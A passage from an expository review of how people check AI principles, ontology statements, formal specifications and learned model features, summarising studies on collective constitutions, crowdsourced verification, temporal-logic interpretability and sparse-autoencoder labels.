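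The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that training on principles could not satisfy, such as reporting illegal activity. This left 275 statements. A program then sorted the participants into two groups by their voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other, and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

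score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This set the cut-off score at 0.723, which the table applies to three invented statements.

| Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants agree | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 88% | 0.77 | Yes |
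| 100% | 40% | 79% | 0.40 | No |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | Yes |

Finally, the researchers merged similar statements, which kept an idea from counting more just because many people had submitted it. They also reworded the statements as instructions for comparing responses. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also described desirable behaviour more often than behaviour to avoid.

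Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seeds. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large reduction for disability. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, its answer explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. However, its answers to political opinion questions represented every group from very conservative to very liberal slightly less well, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. Both models are far less capable than today's, but the comparison shows that changing the written principles can change a model's behaviour.

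For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged examples instead of writing rules. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four responses to each and explained their choices. The model GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mainly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model used these disagreements to propose changes to the document. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and set the rest aside.

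The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two participants agreed. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the document.

### Who the principles represent

A thousand people is a small sample, and neither project drew it from everyone its models affect. Huang and colleagues surveyed only Americans and excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so this filter may have excluded many people. OpenAI's participants had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Both teams accept these limits. Their best reply is that the alternative at the time was a document written by a company's staff, and that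 others can repeat the process with a different public.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that a collective constitution amounts to a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly addresses this objection. The second statement in the table fails despite support from 79% of participants, because most of the smaller group does not agree with it. But the third statement would pass easily even if the 5% who disagree in each group were all people with disabilities, because the program groups people by their votes on all the statements, not by who would bear the consequences.

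Participants also had no control over how OpenAI used their contributions. The company decided which changes to adopt and did not check the final proposals with the people whose rankings had prompted them. One reason not to simply follow the rankings was that people had judged single responses without considering, for example, whether a permissive rule would help someone manipulate politics on a large scale. But if a company can set aside what the public prefers, the process is closer to consultation than to voting.

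Published principles at least let outsiders see what a company has decided. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* considers Constitutional AI more transparent than training on crowd workers' choices, because the public can read and debate the principles. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says outsiders can use the spec to understand and criticise the company's decisions.

### Whether models follow the text

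Readable principles are of limited use if a model does not follow them. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their model followed its constitution. The model tended to agree with principles from the public constitution when shown them, but a model can endorse a principle and still break it. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how far such models follow individual principles. It also cited earlier work in which a few general principles made a model relatively harmless, while specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour.

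The two models were trained identically, so differences in their behaviour must have come from the constitutions. Some of these differences, such as the fall in disability bias, match differences in the text. This shows that the text had an effect, but not that the model follows each principle. OpenAI has tested its models against the Model Spec more directly, on a set of challenging prompts. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reported that the models followed the spec much better than the company's best system of the previous May, but still had significant room for improvement.

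Even if a model obeyed the public constitution perfectly, some decisions would remain open because the constitution does not rank its principles. Participants might support both "be as helpful as possible" and "avoid giving dangerous information" without saying how much help they would give up for safety. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts. In the coffee example, this would be like telling the robot to keep its path short and avoid the laptop, but letting it choose the penalty.

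A future process could ask people about these conflicts directly. If two principles favour different responses to the same request, participants could choose between the responses, much as Merker and colleagues' participants chose between paths. After training, the organisers could show the same participants how the model handles new conflicts and ask whether this is what they meant. The British research agency ARIA has supported work on stakeholder deliberation, including deliberation about formal constraints that a program can check.

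## Checking written categories and formal specifications

After someone writes down a concept or an objective, somebody else should check that the text means what its author intended. How hard this is depends on what the reader has to judge. A colleague can accept or reject a statement in the hydrologist's ontology, such as "every flood plain is a kind of land area", in a few seconds without looking at anything else. But to approve a dozen rules about water levels and times for a floodgate controller, the colleague has to work out everything the gate could do without breaking any of them.

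People have been fairly good at checking written categories when the statements used familiar words, but they did badly at checking formal specifications in the main experiments on that task. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make AI systems safe by mathematical proof.

### One statement at a time

A reasoner can find contradictions in an ontology, but it will miss a false statement that contradicts nothing. Some false statements were never typed by anyone and follow from several axioms that each looked right to their authors. SNOMED CT, a terminology that hospitals use to record diagnoses and treatments, has classed septic shock as a soft-tissue infection and diabetes as a disorder of the abdomen.

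Catching such errors takes someone who understands the words, but large medical ontologies contain too many statements for experts to check each one. Researchers at Stanford University therefore tried paying online workers to help. A program turned each subclass link into a sentence, such as "Microcephalus is a kind of disorder of brain", and showed it with definitions of the terms. The worker answered true or false without having to see the ontology or any logic.

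Small changes in presentation made a large difference in the group's early experiments. On an anatomy ontology, workers did no better than chance at first. They reached 67% when they had to pass a short biology test first, and 82% when they also saw definitions. Experts who saw the same definitions scored 86%. Workers also did better with a plain statement to mark true or false (91%) than with a negative one (77%). They were better at judging concrete concepts than abstract ones, according to Mortensen's 2015 doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing ontology verification*. In a 2007 experiment by Wilkinson's group at the University of British Columbia, most volunteers did not understand the subclass relation ("is a kind of") without training.

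*Using the wisdom of the crowds to find critical errors* (Mortensen, Minty and colleagues, 2014) was the main test of the method. It covered 200 relations from SNOMED CT, chosen because American hospitals used them widely and they were likely to contain errors. Each relation received 25 answers at two cents apiece, so it cost 50 cents to check, compared with $2 for experts. The crowd found 39 errors that nobody had discovered before.

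The crowd also agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another (0.58 and 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is a modest standard, since the experts often disagreed. A second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), compares the crowd with the experts' joint verdict. It is the probability that the crowd's answers make a randomly chosen wrong relation look more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the crowd averaged 0.83, about the same as a single expert.

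### What 25 votes are worth

Most of the crowd's accuracy comes from combining the answers. Suppose each of 25 workers is right 65% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least 13 of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(25, k) × 0.65ᵏ × 0.35²⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 13 to 25, ≈ 0.94.

Real workers often make the same mistake for the same reason, perhaps a misleading term or a web page they all read. In the table, the average worker stays at 65% and only the distribution of mistakes changes.

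| How the mistakes fall | One worker | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, on every question alike | 65% | 94% |
| Workers are right 74% of the time on most questions, but 30% on a misleading fifth | 65% | 80% |
| All workers always give the same answer | 65% | 65% |

In the second row, hiring more workers would not help, because the majority is already right on nearly all the ordinary questions and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones.

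*Ontology Quality Assurance with the Crowd* (Mortensen, Musen and Noy, 2013) reports a small pilot in which 40 workers judged each of 14 statements from SNOMED CT, seven of which were wrong. Individual workers were right a little over 70% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority should have been right on practically every statement. The majority was right on 12 of the 14 (86%), so two statements seem to have misled most of the people who read them.

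The later studies replaced the simple majority with a program that estimates how reliable each worker is and how likely errors are in general. Suppose workers mark 66% of wrong statements false and 72% of correct statements true. A "false" vote then multiplies the odds of an error by 0.66/0.28 ≈ 2.36, and a "true" vote multiplies them by 0.34/0.72 ≈ 0.47. If 8% of statements are wrong, the odds start at 0.08/0.92, and after 13 "false" votes and 12 "true" ones they are

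(0.08/0.92) × 2.36¹³ × 0.47¹² ≈ 0.74,

which is a probability of about 43%. A bare majority for "false" is therefore not quite enough to make an error more likely than not, but one more worker switching to "false" would raise the probability to almost 80%. This calculation also assumes independent mistakes, so when workers share a misconception the program will be much too confident.

### Unfamiliar words

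The method worked much less well on the Gene Ontology, which biologists use to describe what genes do. In *Is the crowd better as an assistant or a replacement* (Mortensen, Telis and colleagues, 2016), five experts judged 200 of the ontology's relations and found 16 errors. The researchers then tried eight versions of the crowd task, varying the website, pay and filters for worker quality. The crowd's AUC ranged from 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.73.

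The program estimated that the average worker was about as able as the workers in the example above. Together, twenty-five independent workers of that ability would have an AUC above 0.99. Either the workers' mistakes were far from independent or the estimates were wrong. Both are plausible, because the program had no correct answers to check against and estimated ability largely from how well workers agreed with one another, which makes a worker who shares a popular misconception look reliable.

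The errors were also related. Nine of the 16 wrongly classed a response to some substance, such as fluoride or ozone, as a response to acid, and five more involved metals. Someone who was unsure what counts as an acid could have got all nine wrong. The experts considered neither definition useful for 114 of the 181 relations on which they reached agreement.

Mortensen and colleagues conclude that a crowd should assist experts by doing the easy checks. They say the crowd did reasonably well on these, but the evidence is shaky. On the relations that all five experts agreed about immediately, the AUC ranged from 0.13 to 0.94 across the eight versions, probably because so few of those relations were wrong that one or two questions could determine the score. They also suggest sending a relation to the crowd only if its terms return plenty of Google results. Gene Ontology terms returned fewer results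 than SNOMED CT terms, but the order reversed when the researchers put the terms in quotation marks.

For an ontology about rivers, the anatomy results are probably a better guide than the genetics ones. *Crowd-based Ontology Engineering with the uComp Protege Plugin* describes an add-on that lets an author send such questions to a crowd from inside Protégé. On a large anatomy ontology, it was 89% and 99% accurate and cut costs by 75%. Statements with "some" and "only", which cause many errors in writing, need more care. In *A Human Computation Approach for Ontology Restrictions Verification*, people checked them best when they saw a diagram and already knew how such restrictions work.

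### Checking with a language model

A language model can now answer the same yes-or-no questions, possibly better than people. In *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025), a model that classified concepts as required or not required reached an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.68 for the human benchmark. Its answers differed from the agreed human ones in 16 cases. The annotators reviewed these cases alongside the model's reasoning, and according to the study, the model had found genuine oversights.

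That review could have been stricter. The annotators saw the model's arguments before deciding, and a model's wrong suggestions had made the ontology engineers who judged competency questions less accurate. The review also covered only disagreements, so it could not find mistakes that the model and the annotators had both made. In *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026), two knowledge engineers with subject expertise checked 429 links that GPT-4o had proposed between ontologies. The study calls such expertise irreplaceable and warns that the model's written justifications are less helpful than their fluency suggests.

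*Crowd-OM* (2026) returns to crowdsourcing to resolve disputed matches between ontologies, arguing that experts are hard to find and have their own biases. A large, varied group should reduce the effect of any one person's bias, but it won't remove a misunderstanding that most of the group shares. The hydrologist should therefore include some statements she already knows to be true or false and see which ones the crowd gets wrong.

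### What a set of rules allows

Engineers often write rules for robots and other machines in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for quantities that change over time. Its two main operators are G, "always", and F, "eventually", each with a time interval. Here is an invented specification for a robot on a grid:

F[0,30](x = 6 ∧ y = 1) ∧ G[0,30](y ≤ 2)

In English, the robot must reach square (6, 1) within the first 30 steps and stay in the bottom two rows throughout. It starts at (1, 1) and wins by reaching a flag at (6, 1). A stationary enemy at (4, 3) catches the robot if the robot comes within one square.

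The specification looks sensible, and a reader can quickly find a plan that wins, straight along the bottom row. But the rules also let the robot travel along the second row, where the enemy catches it. Changing one number changes the verdict:

| Second rule | What the robot can do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Always y ≤ 1 | Only the bottom row, which is safe | Valid |
| Always y ≤ 2 | The bottom row or the second row | Invalid, because it can lose |
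| Always y ≤ 0 | Nothing, since it starts at y = 1 | Invalid, because no plan exists |

If S(p) means that plan p satisfies the specification and W(p) means that it wins, the specification is valid when

∃p S(p) ∧ ∀p [S(p) → W(p)].

One losing plan refutes the second half of this condition, but proving it takes more than examples of winning plans. A person has to find an argument that covers every possible sequence of moves, and there are up to 5³⁰ (about 9 × 10²⁰) of them if the robot can stay put or move in four directions at each step. Someone checking "every flood plain is a kind of land area" can instead rely on what she already knows about flood plains.

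### The capture-the-flag experiment

Engineers commonly describe formal specifications as "human-interpretable". Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, looked for evidence of this in papers from 2012 to 2022. They found 25 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable. Three of these cited social science research in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone but the paper's own authors.

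They then tested 62 adults, mostly members of the public but also some researchers in formal methods, which use logic to specify and verify engineered systems. Thirteen participants counted as familiar with formal methods. After instructions and practice questions with feedback, each person judged 30 scenarios from a game of capture the flag, in which the blue team had to take a flag home while avoiding red players who never moved. Participants saw the starting positions and a specification, then chose among the three verdicts in the table above. They earned more for each correct answer.

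The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text, or decision trees. They were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 right, or 45%. Random guessing would score about 33%. Answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

The form of the specification made no significant difference, which suggests that unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. Participants still preferred the English text. Length and complexity had no significant effect either, but all the specifications were fairly simple. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better (a rank correlation of 0.28), though their results varied a lot.

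Participants also showed an affirmation bias, a tendency to accept specifications whether or not they were valid. They usually judged valid specifications correctly but failed to reject most of those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. This mistake is especially serious in a safety check, which is meant to catch specifications that permit a failure.

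Participants were only slightly more confident when they were right (by 0.09 standard deviations), so their confidence was little help in spotting mistakes. Those who knew formal methods were very confident in general, and no less so when they were wrong.

Taking a vote could make this worse. If each of 25 independent reviewers recognises a dangerous specification only 35% of the time, then by the same calculation as before, a majority recognises it only about 6% of the time.

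### Was the test too hard?

Participants who confused the two kinds of invalid specification lost the point, even though they would still have rejected the specification, which is what matters in practice. The participants were also all new to the game. An engineer who has worked with a floodgate for ten years knows how it tends to fail, and that knowledge could help her more than skill in logic.

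Earlier work gives only limited support to this more hopeful view. Siu and colleagues reanalysed a study in which students and researchers who knew a related logic judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants did better, but they too had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match. Studies from the 1990s found that computer scientists trained in the specification language Z often fell back on everyday habits of reasoning, especially when a formula mentioned real things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did. Everyday habits of reasoning may also explain why the English version of the specifications didn't help.

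A more serious objection is that some of the difficulty came from specifications that lacked the right concepts. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, a follow-up to the experiment, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) deliberately wrote every rule in grid coordinates. They note that the task would have been trivial with rules such as "always stay more than two squares from the enemy" and "eventually reach the goal", which a sensible author would write. Similarly, a floodgate rule about "the town" would be easier to check than one about map references, although the colleague would also have to check the definition of "the town".

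### Making people show their work

Hurley and colleagues tested whether people would do better if they had to explore what a specification allows. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a similar game, this time with only two verdicts, valid or invalid. One group only gave verdicts. The other two groups had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". In one of these two groups, the program also rejected routes that broke the specification.

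| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The overall average was 65%. This is hard to compare with 45%, because guessing would now score 50% and the researchers left out eight people who had given up. Differences between the groups were not significant, but with about 15 people in each, the researchers could easily have missed a real gain of ten points from drawing routes.

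Without feedback, 34% of the routes participants drew broke the specification they were supposed to follow, which means many participants had misread the rules. But reading the rules correctly wasn't enough to judge whether a specification was valid. When a specification was invalid, participants who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They had found winning routes but missed the losing ones. Asking for three winning routes may have encouraged this mistake, since three successes can seem like evidence that the specification is valid.

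One participant described a better strategy, which was to imagine that the robot wants to be caught and check whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, and wonder whether lawyers or forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally, would do better than logicians. Participants in this study were not significantly more or less accurate on valid specifications than on invalid ones, so the affirmation bias may depend on how the task is set up.

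### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), a newer study with better results, shows that reading a formula is much easier than judging everything it allows. People with no training in logic used short temporal-logic queries to ask for examples of a simulated car's behaviour. They were good at interpreting and writing the queries, but some confused "behind" with "in front of", and some ignored the constraints on what the car did in between. Users can see when ignoring a constraint in a query produces the wrong video clip, but the same mistake in a safety specification could go unnoticed until something fails.

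Other recent work has measured something other than whether people notice errors. *SpecSyn* (2026) asked 17 graduate students, all trained in a specification language for C programs, to rate specifications that a language model had written. The students rated these about as highly as the reference versions. But high ratings don't show that the students would have noticed an error, and Siu and colleagues' participants were confident too. *Guided by Stars* (2025) judged how interpretable its learned formulas were by properties such as length and how well they separate categories. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) describes learned STL formulas as human-readable.

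The problem has become more pressing now that anyone can use a language model to translate a sentence into temporal logic. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) treats helping non-experts check the translation as a central challenge. It considers two aids: a short explanation that links each part of the formula to the original sentence, and a timeline depicting the formula. Both should help a reader understand what a formula means, but neither directly shows whether a set of formulas leaves a dangerous gap.

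### Where a proof leaves the trust

The guaranteed-safe-AI framework of Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what is safe, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI system meets the specification. The appeal is that nobody has to trust the AI that designed the system or found the proof. If the verifier is sound, the result is a guarantee of the form

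if the world behaves as the model describes, then the system meets the specification.

People still have to judge whether the model describes the world and whether the specification describes what they want. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who says that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements rather than errors in implementing them. Proving that software meets its requirements would not prevent those accidents.

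Britain's ARIA has funded work on this approach since mid-2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which runs until the end of 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could work under mathematical guarantees in critical areas, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In May 2026 its director, Nora Ammann, set out a revised plan in her *Safeguarded AI* thesis. Because AI had advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, ARIA moved £18 million from training AI models to modelling and verification tools, and turned towards making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

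Ammann writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must then audit carefully. She has in mind harder specifications than those in the game, such as an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

There is a good case for concentrating trust in this way. A specification may be only a few pages long when the program has a million lines. Several independent teams can study the specification and, once they have settled it, reuse it. Ammann points to an American defence programme in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The specification's auditors would also be specialists with weeks to spend, unlike volunteers with a minute or two for each question.

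The experiments give little reason to assume the audit will go well. Participants familiar with formal methods were much more confident but only slightly more accurate. ARIA recognises this difficulty in its plan and seeks tools that would show auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

### Three aids and the evidence for them

Suppose an AI system designs a controller for a floodgate and proves that, in any year, the water at the town bridge has at least a 99.9% chance of staying below four metres. A hydrologist has to decide whether this was the right property to prove.

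An edge case is a situation that only just satisfies the specification, for instance water standing at 3.99 metres for a month. A program can find such cases in STL because the logic assigns each behaviour a margin as well as a verdict. For the robot's rule "always y ≤ 2", the margin is

the smallest value of 2 − y over the 30 steps.

A route along the bottom row has a margin of 1, and one that enters the second row has a margin of 0. If the program displayed a few different routes with margins near 0, a reader could see the robot walk past the enemy. Hurley and colleagues propose this aid but have not tested it. The closest evidence comes from the program that helped people define a concept by searching for borderline images. People found the work easier with the program, but their definitions were at best slightly better than those they wrote by hand.

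A counterexample is a behaviour that meets the specification but violates what people wanted. For example, the controller might keep the town dry by flooding a campsite upstream. A program can search for such violations by itself only if someone has written down that campsites must stay dry. Otherwise, it can only show what the controller might do, and a person has to notice the harm. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example behaviours next to the specification. The follow-up study tested a weaker version, in which people had to invent the examples themselves, and found no significant gain. Program-generated examples could work better because the program would keep searching after its first success, but that still needs testing on people.

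Hidden assumptions may be the hardest of the three. The proof might assume that the river gauge never sticks, or that future rain will resemble the past. Experts leave out what seems obvious to them, as novices did when they wrote ontologies, so a list of unstated assumptions could be very useful. The nearest evidence is from the robot-arm experiments, where people gave better answers when told which feature was unclear. But the researchers already knew which feature to name, while a tool for auditors would have to discover the assumption first. Neither capture-the-flag study tested such a tool.

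Siu and colleagues also suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid. This might counter the affirmation bias, because a reader who has to choose can't simply approve everything she is shown. It would not help if all the options shared the same fault.

A fair test of any of these aids would mix sound specifications with deliberately faulty ones and give the aid to half of the reviewers. The researchers would then count how many faulty specifications each group rejected and how many sound ones it accepted, rather than rely only on ratings of clarity or confidence.

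Until such tests exist, the hydrologist can turn part of the second job into the first. She could have a program generate 100 things the gate might do under the rules and ask colleagues about each one separately: "The gate stays shut for six hours and the campsite floods. Is that acceptable?" People who know the river can answer this without any logic. The limitation is coverage. If 1% of the permitted behaviours are harmful and the program picks at random, the chance that at least one appears among the 100 is

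1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and if only one in 10,000 is harmful, the chance falls to about 1%. The program therefore has to search for troublesome cases deliberately, for example among those with the smallest margins. She should also mix in a few behaviours that are plainly unacceptable, because colleagues who approve those have stopped reading carefully.

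## Inspecting the concepts a model has learned

The hydrologist can read the rules for a floodgate, even though they are hard to check. A network that has learned to recognise flood plains from survey reports or aerial photographs has only activations and no written definition, so someone has to turn the activations into a form she can judge.

One way to help a non-expert inspect what a model has learned is to show her the inputs that activate some part of the network most strongly, perhaps ten photographs of riverside meadows. A tool can also highlight the region of each photograph that caused the activation. Another AI model can summarize the examples in a short label, such as "land beside rivers". Newer tools describe activations in whole sentences or answer questions about them.

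### Splitting activations into features

Many of the features that people inspect come from sparse autoencoders, the networks that researchers train to separate mixed activations. An autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns a list of activations x into a longer list of feature strengths z, replacing any negative result with zero:

z = max(0, Wx + b)

Each feature also has a pattern v, which is a list as long as x. The decoder multiplies each pattern by its feature's strength and adds up the results:

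x̂ = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + …

Training adjusts W, b and the patterns over many inputs until x̂ is close to x. It also forces most of the strengths to be zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. This constraint, the "sparse" part, pushes the autoencoder to reconstruct each input from a few features.

Take the three activations for Mill Meadow from the earlier example: 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. Suppose the autoencoder has learned four patterns, A = (1, 0, 1), B = (1, 1, 0), C = (0, 1, 1) and D = (0, 0, 1). It can rebuild the activations from two of them:

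0.8 × (1, 0, 1) + 0.1 × (1, 1, 0) = (0.9, 0.1, 0.8)

If it were allowed only one feature, it could keep A and return (0.8, 0, 0.8), which is still close. Nothing in this process refers to rivers, so someone still has to name A by looking at the reports where A is strong.

Real autoencoders are much larger. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used a set of autoencoders that split the 2,304 activations at each of a small language model's 26 layers into 16,384 features, more than 400,000 in total. GPT-4o-mini had labelled each feature based on the passages that activated it most.

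### What a short label leaves out

One of these features was labeled "references to plants and plant-related topics". A user of the ConceptViz program noticed a passage that activated the feature strongly even though it used "plant" to mean a factory. The feature seems to respond to the word itself as well as to vegetation, but the label mentioned only vegetation.

Another feature seemed to be about heroes in films. When the user typed other names, the feature responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. Someone who had read only the label would probably have expected it to respond to all three.

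*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that some of the labels GPT-4o wrote were plainly incorrect. It also describes a feature that responds most to the English phrase "living room" and not at all to French, a difference that a label giving only the meaning would not show.

Labels for concepts in image models have similar problems. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) used a program to label six concepts in an image classifier with common English words. The program did well on balls and jerseys, but a concept the researchers described as "limbs" was labelled "flexible", even though they had picked the best of the program's top three suggestions.

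### Four tests of understanding

Researchers use several tests to find out whether people have understood a feature. The tests measure different things, so a high score on one doesn't show that people would do well on another.

| Test | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the intruder among examples | The examples share something people can see | What they share |
| Name the concept | People can put a common property into words | Whether the name fits other inputs |
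| Predict when or where the feature activates | The person's idea works on new inputs | Whether the feature affects the model's decision |
| Predict the model's output | The person can anticipate some decisions | Whether she is right for the right reason |

De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) used versions of the first two in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*. Their image classifier learns concepts during training, without people naming them, and uses those concepts to make its decisions. They compared it with BotCL, an earlier classifier of this kind, in a study where 72 people each answered 18 questions, nine about each classifier.

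In some questions, participants saw five images and had to pick the one that didn't belong. In others, they saw four images from a concept and had to pick another that belonged with them. In the rest, they named a set of images in one or two words, or wrote "no pattern".

People found the intruder up to 25 percentage points more often with the new classifier's concepts than with BotCL's, and completed the set correctly up to 64 points more often. These are the largest gains, and the typical gain was smaller. Different people also gave the new classifier's concepts more similar names. The participants were mostly in their twenties and had varied levels of expertise, but De Santis and colleagues pooled their answers, so we can't tell from the study how the least expert did.

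People can answer an intruder test question correctly while disagreeing about what the concept is. In one sample question, the odd image out is the only bird and also the only animal with a black coat. People will get it right whether they think the concept is "animals other than birds" or "animals with light coats".

### How many right answers could be luck

Suppose the hydrologist answers ten intruder questions about one feature, with five photographs in each. If she guesses, she has a 20% chance of being right each time, and her chance of getting five or more right is

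P(5 or more) = Σ C(10, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 10, ≈ 0.033.

Five right answers are fairly good evidence that she has seen a real pattern, but four are not, because someone guessing would get four or more about 12% of the time.

The 3% applies to a single feature, so if she tests 200 meaningless features this way, she should expect six or seven to pass by luck. With 20 questions per feature and a pass mark of ten, she should expect about one false pass in every 400 features. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts the structure of proteins, used at least 24 trials per feature and also required half of the answers to be right. Someone guessing would reach that mark at most one time in a thousand.

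The test works on text too. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed people four passages that activated a feature and one that didn't, with words highlighted in all five. People picked the intruder 65% of the time across 56 features, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the strongest activations. For about one feature in seven, they picked it less than 30% of the time. These people were the researchers themselves, so newcomers might do worse.

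Paulo and Belrose left naming out of the task because a person can grasp a pattern without having a word for it. They also gave the task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its scores ranked the features much as the human scores did (a correlation of 0.85). A language model could therefore screen thousands of features and leave a person to examine the promising ones, though Claude tended to underrate features that people understood.

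### Whether highlighting helps

Ten photographs of riverside meadows also share grass, sky and perhaps cows. Highlighting could show the hydrologist which of these the feature responds to. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested highlighting on 200 concepts from their classifier, half from an early layer and half from a late one. For each concept, they prepared two versions of a set of ten images, one with highlights and one without. They added 60 sets from a similar network without a sparse autoencoder for comparison, and divided the resulting 460 questions into ten groups of 46.

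Thirty-eight volunteers each completed one group, rating from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent each set looked. They rated the classifier's concepts well above those from the comparison network. Highlighting raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about half a point on average and had less effect on late-layer ones. This makes sense because early layers tend to respond to simple patterns such as curves, which are hard to pick out from a whole photograph. The rating for one concept, upward-facing curves, rose by 2.5 points.

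Each set had only about four raters, so the changes for single concepts are unreliable. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also plot the comparison only for concepts that scored 2.5 or less without highlights. Some of those probably scored low by chance and would have scored higher with new raters even without highlights, which exaggerates the benefit of highlights.

The study also collected volunteers' opinions without checking them, so a volunteer who thought a concept meant "dogs" when it meant "brown fur" could still give it a 5.

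### Newer models were no easier to read

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people could predict which images activate a given part of a model. Over 1,900 online workers examined 767 units, mostly single neurons or similar parts, from nine image models. For each unit, workers saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more, so guessing would be right half the time.

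People scored about 80% for every model when the examples were natural photographs. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old, and the most recent designs were slightly harder. Images that a program had generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible helped people less than photographs did.

The 80% score came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were the ones that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested two of the models with slightly less extreme images, from the top and bottom 1% of activations, scores dropped sharply, and with artificial examples they fell almost to chance. A person who has studied a unit's best examples may therefore understand little of what it does on ordinary images, including the doubtful fields that matter more to the hydrologist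 than a perfect riverside meadow.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. They repeated it for two of the models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, apparently because the weakly activating images helped them rule out a wrong answer. For instance, if pictures of corn activate a unit only weakly, a new picture of corn is probably not the one that activates it strongly.

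In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 80%. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that ViT-B/32 is really the more readable of the two. But people had less room to improve on ResNet-50's higher baseline. As a share of the room available, the gains are

(83 − 60) / (100 − 60) ≈ 57% for ResNet-50,

(80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6) ≈ 57% for ViT-B/32.

It seems safest to say that the test can't separate them.

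Colin and colleagues then designed tests that participants could not answer by ruling out a wrong option. They used features from sparse autoencoders, which avoids much of the dispute over whether single neurons have one meaning, and chose the features that mattered most to each model's decisions. Participants saw examples with highlights. Some then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to activate, while others described the feature and said how confident they were. The results cover 377 people recruited online.

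| Model | Clicking on the right place (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions (0 to 1) | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, a smaller version | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
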